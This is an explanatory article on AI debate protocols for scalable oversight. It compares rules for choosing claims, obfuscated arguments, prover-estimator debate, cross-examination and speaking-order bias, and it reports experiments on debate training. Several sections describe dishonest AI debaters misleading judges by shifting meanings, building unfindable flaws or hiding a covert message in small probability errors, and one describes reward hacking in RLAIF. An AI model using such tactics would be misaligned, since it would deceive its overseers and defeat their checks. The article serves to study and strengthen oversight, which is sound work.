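Suppose Alice gets both halves wrong, claiming five primes in each, and Bob objects to both counts. Under the answer-latest rule, she must answer the more recent objection first, but the older one stays open and she may have to answer it later. In a recursive debate, only one objection goes forward. If it is the one about the upper half, Alice will never have to defend her count for the lower half, even though she contested Bob's objection to it.

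This makes no difference if Bob plays perfectly, since either objection is enough to beat his opponent. It matters when one of his objections is much easier to win than the other. The topic can then switch between rounds, and whoever chooses the next claim controls the switch.

### Who should choose the next claim?

In the counting game, Bob chooses which claim to debate, which makes sense because he is looking for the error. In Barnes and colleagues' rules, both debaters make arguments and raise objections, so neither is the obvious one to choose. They left the question open, and in their tests they let the dishonest debater decide, "in order to be conservative". If the honest debater still wins, the result doesn't depend on a favourable choice of topic. This rule can only be used in tests, because in real use nobody knows in advance which debater is dishonest.

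When Alice chooses the topic and Bob raises both a decisive objection and a doubtful one, she can contest both and pick the doubtful one. Bob does better to raise only objections he is confident of winning, so the rule discourages long lists of weak points. But Alice can also raise objections to Bob's argument, and if he contests a confusing one, she can make that the topic.

An honest debater might therefore concede a false objection. If he has an 85% chance of winning a round about the objection, but would have an 88% chance if he conceded it and the debate ended there, he does better to concede. Yet if the debaters concede every objection, the judge is told to assume that the objections were probably valid. Barnes and colleagues thought this instruction was probably wrong, because what the judge can infer from a concession depends on when debaters choose to concede, which depends in turn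 on how the judge will react.

Barnes and Christiano later suggested letting both debaters propose a topic and choosing between the two at random. But a dishonest debater could keep proposing the same question, and the debate might never reach a claim the judge could understand. Their solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to pick the next topic. If neither is willing to do so, the debate ends.

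The team also let debaters use any round to debate whether the claims made so far favour one answer over the other. If a debater divides the iceberg puzzle in a misleading way and then says only true things, the honest debater has no false claim to attack, but can make the division itself the next topic. The team added cross-examination to deal with a different problem, which was that the meaning of claims shifted between rounds.

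### What if nobody can find the false claim?

All of these rules depend on Bob knowing which claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an *obfuscated argument*, a flawed argument so large that neither debater can find the faulty step.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so Bob can be sure that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself. Alice says it has none. She picks a number X and claims that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to find a factor to be sure which. If he guesses each time, and Alice keeps splitting the range he chooses in two, the chance that the range still contains a particular factor after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

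The same trick works in ordinary logic. To defend a false conclusion F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first claim is false, but the second is true because in logic a false statement implies anything. Bob can't tell which claim to attack, and Alice can defend either one by repeating the trick with a new statement.

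Something similar happened in the physics debates, when Barnes was playing both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, the two jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one jet would go farther. She was fairly certain this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

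Alice isn't evading in these cases. She can answer any objection Bob makes, usually truthfully. Bob struggles because the rules require a precise objection, and he can honestly say only that there is a mistake somewhere.

The judge can't just reject every long argument that depends on every step, because honest arguments can also have this structure. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano admit that RSA-2048 is an easy case, since Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than following his test. But they thought they could construct less obvious examples for every physics question they were studying.

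They concluded that the PSPACE result had raised hopes too high, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters' power is limited, people can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw it had. The argument must therefore be fairly small, or robust enough to survive a few errors. One response is to give up recursion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed protocols in which an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. But the debaters then have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check.

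### Letting Bob say how unsure he is

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. That subclaim is the topic of the next round, and a person judges the final round.

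In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised in July 2026, Alice gains points after the opening if Bob's new probabilities don't fit his previous one and she predicted the direction of the change. She also gains points at the end if the human judgement shows that he was wrong in the direction she predicted. If she picks the wrong direction, she loses points. The stakes rise each round, so one late success can outweigh her earlier losses.

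Suppose Alice makes a true claim and Bob rates it at 20%. If he then gives honest probabilities for her subclaims, they will imply that the claim is much more likely than 20%, and she scores. If he keeps lying, the judge's verdict at the end will expose him.

Suppose Alice's claim is false. She has split it into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can rate each at 90%. Whichever she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1 and she gains very little. If she does the same in the next round, his error will be about 0.01. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because Alice gets points only by showing where his probabilities are wrong. Letting her choose the next claim is safe for the same reason. Under the earlier rules she could escape an objection by choosing the topic, but here the choice helps her only if she knows something Bob didn't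 account for in his estimate.

The same defence works for a dishonest Bob, though. Suppose Alice has a correct ten-step proof whose conclusion depends on every step. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong but he doesn't know which, so he rates each step at 90% and the conclusion at 0%. These numbers are consistent, and he is off by only 10 percentage points on each step, so Alice gains almost nothing even though she is right.

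The protocol therefore guarantees a fair result for an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*. The number ρ (rho) measures stability. If each answer to a subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ times ε. In the ten-step proof, a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 10. An argument from many pieces of evidence, most of which could individually be wrong without changing the conclusion, has a lower ρ. If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them whether or not they are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety.

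The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error. The corrected theorem limits how much computing Bob needs relative to Alice, but the limit includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The guarantee also holds only on average across many questions, so Alice might still lie successfully on some of them.

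In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol, Barnes praised the theory but said it didn't solve the examples from the 2020 work. She objected that it excludes any argument in which small errors can add up, such as a proof that needs every step. But she thought obfuscation might be less of a problem than she had feared. Her method for building obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim, and the honest debaters in her experiments could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

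But independence is hard to establish. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by someone who doesn't work on debate protocols, points out that the 2025 paper got stability from a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. Ten reports relying on one faulty measurement would look stable and all be wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving also list this as an open problem. In the same discussion, Irving added that Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows. If she is a much stronger model, she may be able to hide things from him.

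### A training test that went nowhere

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this game. Two copies of a small Llama model debated whether a given answer to a reading-comprehension question was correct. The passages were often several thousand words long. Stronger models replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give more accurate probabilities, and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for splits that led to correct answers.

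Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover behaved almost exactly as it had before training. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better than the original 1 billion parameter versions.

In a sample debate after training, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability close to 50%, although it had access to the whole passage. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the claim it was meant to support, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The protocol confined each round to one subclaim, but the debate still changed topic. Recursion can't prevent topic switching unless something also checks that each subclaim is relevant to the claim above it.

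Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the protocol. They blame a mismatch between its incentives and what models learn in training, and argue that the cause is structural and not just a lack of scale. The experiment can't settle that, because the models were small and the debates shallow. It also didn't test obfuscation directly, and the estimator learned from the correct answers to its subclaims instead of from the protocol's own rewards. Since the prover hardly changed, the study shows that this training set-up failed, but gives little evidence of how a well-trained prover would play.

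### Picking the next claim at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that takes the choice of topic away from both debaters. Alice answers a question, splits it into subquestions and answers those too. Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for combining the answers. If the combined result doesn't match her original answer, or the split isn't valid under the rule, she loses immediately. This partly remedies the drifting subclaims in Guan and Hou's debates, provided that people can recognise a valid split.

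Bob then has two options, neither of which requires him to know which answer is false. He can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small mistakes, in which case she loses. Otherwise, he picks one of her answers at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, and that answer becomes the next topic. After a set number of rounds, a person checks the remaining answer.

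Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 80 papers and Alice says that 60 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 40 do, so she must be wrong about at least 20 of the 60. If Bob checks one of the 60 at random, he has at least a 1 in 3 chance of finding a false answer. If she had said 41, a single mistake could change the result, and his chance might be only 1 in 41.

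The measure behind this is *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. A group of answers is critical if changing all of them would change the conclusion. Each answer gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every critical group add up to at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible total weight of all the answers. In the example, every critical group includes at least 20 of the 60 supporting papers, so it is enough to give each of the 60 a weight of 1/20, for a total of 3.

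Bob picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to these weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a critical group, because correcting them would change the conclusion. This group weighs at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same bound holds in every round, so with d rounds of splitting, one run of the debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

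With ρ = 3 and d = 4, a single run has a 1 in 81 chance of catching the error, but about 371 independent runs give a 99% chance of catching it at least once. If Alice split every claim into 80 parts, there would be about 41 million final answers to check exhaustively. The number of runs needed rises quickly with depth, however. With eight rounds instead of four, a 99% chance would take about 30,000 runs.

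Within one run, the claims that Bob doesn't pick are dropped for good, as in the earlier recursive rules. Repeating the debate gives any claim that matters to the result a chance of coming up in another run, so Alice can't protect a weak claim by steering the debate elsewhere.

Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses only people's verdicts and no information about how they reach them. With four rounds and a sensitivity of at least 3 at every split, any method that is right 99% of the time needs at least 80 verdicts. Their guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which makes it harder to learn.

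The protocols make different assumptions:

| Protocol | Who picks the next claim | What the protocol assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Counting game of Irving and colleagues | Bob | Bob can always find the false claim, however much computing it takes |
| Recursive rules of Barnes and colleagues | Left open (the dishonest debater in tests) | The honest debater can find the flaw and state it briefly |
| Prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Alice | Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim; Bob has similar knowledge and somewhat more computing power |
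| October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues | Chance, with odds that Bob calculates | Alice has an argument with low sensitivity and can answer every subclaim; everyone agrees on how the answers combine |

The mathematical guarantees also assume that the judge's final verdict is correct, which matters a great deal when a debate runs hundreds of times. In theory, an honest Alice wins every run of the October protocol, so a single loss proves that her answer was wrong. But if the judge wrongly rejected 1 in 100 true answers, an honest Alice would have about a 98% chance of losing at least once in 371 runs. She would lose about four runs on average, compared with about eight for a dishonest Alice whom Bob catches at the minimum rate. Developers would have to consider how often Alice loses, not just whether she does, and they would need many more runs to reliably tell an honest Alice from a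 dishonest one.

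## What stops a debater from changing what a claim meant?

A debater can answer every challenge promptly and still avoid the point by changing what an earlier claim meant. Suppose Alice makes an ambiguous claim. One meaning is true but doesn't support her conclusion, and the other would support it but is false. If Bob disputes the claim, she defends the first meaning, and if he disputes the step from the claim to the conclusion, she defends the second. The answer-latest rule doesn't stop her, because she always answers the latest challenge, and only once.

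Barnes and colleagues compare this shift in meaning to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged. They ran into the problem mostly after introducing recursive debate. Each round takes a claim out of its context, and the 250-character limit leaves little room to define a concept that is new to the judge.

For example, in the primes dispute, Alice supports her count of five primes up to 10 by claiming that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

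| What Bob disputes | How Alice answers | Does "between 5 and 10" include 5? |
|---|---|---|
| There are 3 primes up to 5 | They are 2, 3 and 5 | It doesn't matter |
| There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | They are 5 and 7 | Yes |
| The two counts can be added together | They can, because the second range starts after 5 | No |

Alice has counted 5 twice, but each answer is true under the meaning she gives it. In a free-text debate, Bob could quote her second and third answers side by side. In a recursive debate, he can pursue only one objection, so he gets only one of those answers.

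When a claim has just two meanings, Bob can ask Alice which one she intends before he chooses his objection. This stops working when a term has more meanings than the debaters have room to distinguish. The judge can't simply penalize vague claims either, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will also make them.

### What does an iceberg displace?

Barnes and colleagues encountered this problem in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills out of the tub.

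Some invented numbers make the trick easier to see. Suppose the ice weighs as much as 90 litres of water, and that 70 litres of ice and a 20-litre bubble lie below the waterline. Together they displace 90 litres, as they must for the iceberg to float. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice settles until 90 litres of it lie below the waterline. The ice now displaces 20 litres more than before, but the iceberg including the bubble displaced 90 litres both before and after, so the tub doesn't overflow.

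If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but no water spills. If it means the ice and the bubble together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could therefore defend either half of the argument by choosing the meaning that made that half true.

The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge, but has only a few hundred characters to cover two meanings and two stages of the argument. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably. The phrase also had other possible meanings, since an iceberg displaces some air as well as water. The researchers expected the problem to get much worse in subjects less familiar than volume and displacement.

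### Questioning an earlier copy

Their remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent taken from an earlier point in the debate. It has five steps:

1. Bob picks something Alice wrote earlier, which can be a claim, an objection or an answer she gave under cross-examination. He writes a question about it in up to 200 characters.
2. The system running the debate restores a copy of Alice as she was just after writing that text. The copy doesn't know what anyone has written since, or which of her claims Bob has attacked.
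3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters.
4. Bob can ask again a moderate number of times, such as ten. The copies can't communicate with one another.
5. Bob can show the judge a question and its answer in place of an argument. The transcript names the debater whose copy answered.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it uses none of the judge's time until Bob quotes an answer.

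In the primes dispute, Bob asks a copy of Alice to define "between 5 and 10" in mathematical notation. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so Bob attacks the claim that it contains two. If the copy had included 5, he would have attacked the addition instead. If different copies gave different definitions, he could show the judge the contradiction.

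In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilled water. If the copy says both, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. The dishonest debater has to either commit to one meaning, which exposes the flaw, or give inconsistent answers.

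Cross-examination fixes what Alice meant but not the order in which she must answer challenges, so she can leave one open and come back to it later. If the protocol allows re-defence, she can also replace a defeated answer, but she has to present the new answer as a change. The once-only rule, by contrast, prevents her from openly revising an answer but leaves her free to reinterpret it.

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* explains that students in American policy debate also cross-examine each other, for three minutes after each of the main opening speeches. But they question the speaker, who remembers the whole debate and may guess where a question is leading, while a copy of an AI debater from an earlier round has much less information to guess from.

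A dishonest Bob can also exploit the repeated tries. If each copy of an honest Alice has a 5% chance of wording its answer badly, Bob has about a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer in ten tries, and he can show the judge that one and leave out the rest. Showing all ten answers would prevent this, but the judge would have more to read.

Barnes and colleagues describe cross-examination as promising in several practical examples, but they give no success rates. In August 2020, Barnes asked for volunteers skilled at argument and deception to play the dishonest debater against trained honest debaters. Cross-examination can't expose an obfuscated argument, because a copy of the debater who made it can truthfully say it doesn't know where the flaw is.

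### A computation too large for the judge to read

In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes everything in PSPACE. NEXP consists of the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if they are exponentially long.

The argument starts with a computation that takes an exponential number of steps and uses more memory than the judge could read about. Alice makes a false claim about what the memory contains at the end. In an ordinary recursive debate, she would describe the memory at the start, the middle and the end, and Bob would pick the half of the computation that contains a mistake. But a short description leaves out most of the memory, so it fits an enormous number of possible states. Once Bob picks a half, Alice fills in the missing details of the middle state to suit that half, and she would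 have filled them in differently for the other.

With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate what a particular memory cell contained at a particular step. The copy doesn't know which half he will attack, so it can't adjust its answer to his choice. If each such question has one answer that the copies give more than half the time, these answers together form a complete record of the computation, as if Alice had written it all out at the start.

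Since Alice's claim about the end of the computation is false, the record must break the computation's rules in at least one step. Bob keeps halving the computation until he reaches such a step. Each step involves only a few memory cells, so the judge can read them. If Alice gives the same values for these cells as her copies do, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If she gives different values, Bob questions several copies from the start of the debate and shows the judge an answer that contradicts hers.

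Bob has to know what the copies will answer to tell which half to attack. The proof assumes he does, on the grounds that the two debaters are copies of the same model and know the same things. A reader objected that two copies could spend their effort on different things, each working out its own case. Someone replied by suggesting that the debaters also share their internal computations, but said the details were uncertain.

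Like the PSPACE result, the proof assumes unlimited computing power. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano put the limit at a much more modest class called MA, which is roughly the set of problems where a debater can write out a proof of manageable length and the judge can check it using random choices. The jump to NEXP is therefore a reason to think that cross-examination deals with ambiguity, but a poor guide to how much real debaters could prove by using it.

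### Can people stand in for the copies?

Nobody can return a human debater to an earlier state, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes for doing this in experiments with people.

One substitute is to replay part of the debate. If Alice answers a question about an earlier claim in a way Bob didn't expect, the debate goes back to the round in which she made the claim. She states what she meant, and the debate continues from there, with Bob free to choose different moves. If a debate reaches the end without a replay, both debaters could predict every answer they wanted to use. But a debater who is losing could keep demanding replays, so the method depends on good faith. The debaters also have to tell each other a lot in advance about how they will answer questions.

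The other substitute gives Alice and Bob a teammate each, who leaves the room before the debate. The debaters can write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed a meaning to suit the current argument, he can challenge her answer. Alice's teammate then reads the debate and notes up to the disputed claim and answers the same question. Bob's teammate reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Alice's teammate. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins the debate.

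If Alice hasn't changed her meaning, the two answers should look alike, but Bob's teammate would still guess correctly half the time. A reader pointed out that any team with less than a 50% chance of winning should therefore challenge at once, even if it suspects nothing. A team with a 10% chance could raise it to about 50%. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested the method and expected it to need more work.

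Another reader suggested restricting the challenge to yes-or-no questions, with Bob winning if Alice and her teammate disagree. Bob could then ask a question so obscure that two honest people would probably answer it differently. Alice's team could also agree beforehand to say "yes" to everything.

Barnes and Christiano dropped the guessing in their December 2020 version. The teammate, who has seen the debate only up to the disputed claim, answers Bob's questions in Alice's place. This rewards debaters for writing clear notes. But the teammate is a different person and may misunderstand an honest debater's claim.

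### Refusing to commit

An evasive debater can also try to answer every question without taking a position. If Bob asks whether a claim is true, the copy of Alice might reply that he has framed it badly and that it is neither true nor false. Every copy could give this answer, so Bob would have no contradiction to show the judge.

Barnes and colleagues reply that Alice can't then use the claim to support her case, because Bob can quote her refusal to affirm it. To argue for anything, she has to make some specific claims, and her copies should be able to commit to those. If a copy objects to Bob's question, he can rephrase it, and if the copy still won't answer, he can show the judge the exchange.

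This puts an evasive debater at a disadvantage, but Alice might bring the claim back in different words, and the judge would have to recognise it. Some refusals to answer are also honest. For example, a biologist may have good reasons not to give a plain yes or no when asked whether viruses are alive. Barnes and colleagues accept that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination.

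Barnes and colleagues also worry about how models would learn to play, because a debater has to agree with its earlier copies while remaining unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose if they choose different moves and can't coordinate in secret. The other team can beat predictable players, but players who choose at random will often fail to match their teammates. Barnes and colleagues think such a game has no stable solution, so training might never converge.

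### Writing everything down first

The 2024 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination differently. In the simplest one, Alice writes out every step of her work and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads only that step and the earlier parts it depends on. Alice has committed to the whole argument before Bob chooses, so she can't adapt the rest to his choice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination as letting the debaters and the judge question separate copies of the debaters that can't communicate. The judge also doesn't have to read the whole transcript. With a language model, developers can get the effect of a separate copy by removing the debate's earlier messages from the text the model reads.

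A second protocol allows for differences in people's judgements. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. In an example about whether caffeine helps students learn, she gives a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in one study. A random draw with this probability then decides whether the record lists the study as flawed. Each debater gets a random number from a copy of the other, and the protocol combines the two numbers so that neither debater can rig the draw.

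Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then asks many people whether there is a flaw, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to 3/4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest debater can win at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable.

The number of human judgements required depends on K, a limit on how much small errors in the probabilities can change the final answer. It doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But even with K = 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million judgements to settle one dispute. That is far too many for practical use, though a tighter analysis might reduce the number.

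*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post about the same work, notes that a model may have learned shortcuts that would take impractically many steps to spell out for human judges. Recursion would shorten the work, but it would also let obfuscated arguments back in. The post suggests that Bob could test whether Alice can solve such problems by giving her similar ones whose answers he has planted.

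### Does a correct verdict make the debate safe?

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses the second of these protocols to argue that a debater can win honestly and still influence the judge on another matter. In the paper's example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe. She could choose accurate evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Nobody has asked about the cause, so her opponent has no false claim to attack and no unclear one to question.

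The mathematical result covers a narrower case. Bob can only estimate the right probabilities, so he has to tolerate small errors in Alice's, and she can hide a message in those errors. With K = 1, she can shift every probability by up to about 0.0004 with almost no effect on her chance of winning.

Suppose the true probability at every step is 50%. Alice reports 50.04% if neglect caused the damage and 49.96% if it didn't. After 10 million steps, the record will contain about 5,004,000 yeses in the first case and 4,996,000 in the second. Chance typically changes the total by only about 1,600, so anyone who knows the code can read the message. Holland and colleagues proved that the amount disclosed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the shift in the reported probability, until most of the secret has been disclosed.

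A message spread over millions of steps is unlikely to sway a judge who reads only one of them. Holland and colleagues measure the information in the record, whether or not the judge notices it, so their result matters most when people keep and reuse transcripts. It is weak evidence about the bridge example, where a few well-chosen sentences could influence the judge.

A partial remedy is to let Bob object if Alice's errors tend to go in the same direction over a series of recent steps. With K = 1, checking about 280 steps together is enough to catch a shift of 0.0004. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, but an Alice who shifts her probabilities wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to check every step in the series instead of just one.

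Alice could get around this check by shifting the odd-numbered steps one way and the even-numbered steps the other. Her errors would then average almost zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message.

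## How much do speaking order, the last word and extra rounds matter?

The last speaker in a debate can make a claim that nobody gets to refute. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski (2020) worked out how this affects a debater choosing between conceding and lying. In his version of debate, the judge scores each reply as it arrives instead of picking a winner at the end. A debater whose reply seems to refute the previous argument earns 1 point, and the other debater loses 2. Concessions and unconvincing replies earn nothing. After each turn, the debate has some chance of ending.

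His example is a debate about what someone should do with a $100 bill they found.

| Turn | Debater | What the debater says | Alice's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Buy a kitten | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Bob | You may move somewhere that bans pets, so buy doughnuts for your colleagues | −2 | +1 |
| 3 | Alice | A friend would take the kitten, and your colleagues avoid doughnuts | +1 | −2 |
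| 4 | Bob | I concede | 0 | 0 |

Both finish on −1, although Alice's proposal survived. The points exist to shape each reply, so the totals don't show who was right.

Suppose Alice has no honest answer to Bob's latest objection, but can think of a lie that would convince the judge for now and earn her one point. Bob will refute the lie if he gets another turn. If the debate ends first, which happens with probability p, she keeps the point. Otherwise she loses c points from her score. On average, the lie earns her 1 − c(1 − p) points, compared with 0 for conceding.

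| Penalty | Average value of the lie | Value if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | p | +0.1 |
| 2 points | 2p − 1 | −0.8 |

With a penalty of 1, lying beats conceding however small the chance that Alice gets the last word. With a penalty of 2, lying is better only if the debate is more likely than not to end before Bob replies. The difference between the two penalties grows if she lies at every opportunity. If the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn (p = 0.1), she would tell about five lies on average, and would gain about half a point with a penalty of 1 but lose about four points with a penalty of 2.

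If the judge gives a single verdict at the end, a debater who has already lied loses little by lying again, since a slim chance of winning is better than none. Demski's running score deducts points for each further lie, but it deters evasion less. By the time Alice has to reply, she has already lost 2 points to Bob's objection, and she scores 0 whether she concedes or changes the subject.

### Should both debaters be able to lose?

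With the 2-point penalty, the debaters' combined score falls by 1 whenever one refutes the other. Vojtěch Kovařík, whose earlier analysis Demski quotes, argued that one side's gain should always equal the other's loss. He imagined a debater who spots a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should speak up if a confused judge declares a draw, but it is safer to keep quiet if confusion means both sides lose.

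Demski's penalty can silence an honest debater in a similar way. Suppose Bob's true objection has an 80% chance of convincing the judge, and Alice has a 50% chance of replying with a convincing lie. With a 2-point penalty, Bob would lose 0.2 points on average by objecting, so he does better to concede. With a 1-point penalty, he would gain 0.3 on average. Demski accepts that debaters who doubt their opponent's honesty may sensibly resign at once.

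Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection in the comments. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest debate from a dishonest one, whatever the scoring. Debate therefore has to assume that a dishonest debater eventually runs out of convincing replies. Demski preferred the weaker assumption that convincing lies are harder to find during training, but he conceded that he hadn't given much of an argument for his scoring. The calculation still explains why a debater who might get the last word may prefer a lie to a concession.

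Shah argued that an honest first speaker should always win a debate of unlimited length because, as in recursive debate, each objection to the speaker's supporting claims would bring the debate closer to something the judge can check.

Demski replied that the opponent might not dispute those claims at all. If one debater breaks 2 + 2 = 4 into smaller sums, the other can ignore them, offer a separate argument that the answer is 5, and demand to know which step of it is wrong. Neither debater has then answered the other's challenge. Demski accepted Shah's conclusion only if the rules make the second debater dispute the first one's claims, or if the judge treats repeated dodging as a sign of lying.

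### Does the second speaker have an advantage?

When debaters take turns, the second speaker gets more chances to reply as well as the last word. If each speaks three times, the second can respond to all three of the first speaker's statements, but the first can respond to only two of the second's. Simultaneous turns are fairer because each debater can respond to two of the other's statements, but they leave two final statements unanswered instead of one.

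*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference between simultaneous and alternating turns, and changing the number of turns had little effect. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, arguing about nine sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. That model is now several generations old, and the study didn't train it to win debates.

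Speaking order can also bias judges without changing their average accuracy. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time when the honest debater speaks second and 60% of the time when the honest debater speaks first. If both orders are equally common, these judges are right 70% of the time overall, the same as unbiased judges who are right 70% of the time in either order.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contested matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. Each of the six pairings of models produced 290 debates with alternating turns. If order made no difference, the second speaker would usually win between 128 and 162 of these. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more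 than that.

The exception was the pairing of the strongest debater, OpenAI's o3, with the weakest, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Speaking order has little effect when one debater is much stronger than the other. The models took turns speaking first, so if o3 won nearly every debate, the second speaker would win about half.

However, the design may exaggerate the bias. Before each debate, one model read a description of the judge and then chose which side to defend. The researchers wrote this description to conflict with the model's own view, and models often switched sides to suit it. But the real judge was not instructed to fit the description, and on average it picked the same side in about 86% of the debates on a given question. If the model that chose a side also spoke first, the second speaker may often have been left with the easier side to defend.

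Several later experiments avoid the problem by using simultaneous turns. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* does so because of the bias towards second speakers, and also swaps the order in which the two arguments appear. Under these rules, debate raised the share of human judges who picked the true statement from 41.3%, somewhat worse than guessing, to 57.6%. Hearing one expert argue for one side brought no improvement.

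Results with AI judges were mixed. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. Every debate used simultaneous turns, so the experiment can't show how much the simultaneous turns contributed to these results.

### Training a solver against a critic

These experiments tested models without further training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to supply the reward for training. They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge scores the model's work. The usual danger is reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task.

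Alice wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and then Bob wrote a critique. One model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both parts. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for being right.

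| What determines Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, after reading her solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The true answer | 77.3% |

Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, a modest improvement of 2 percentage points. The researchers attach more importance to what happened after Alice's accuracy peaked. Without Bob, it fell while her rewards kept rising, but with him it stayed close to its peak. This matters because on tasks with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't know when to stop training.

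The 2-point difference is based on three training runs without Bob and four with him. The researchers acknowledge that their statistical test makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

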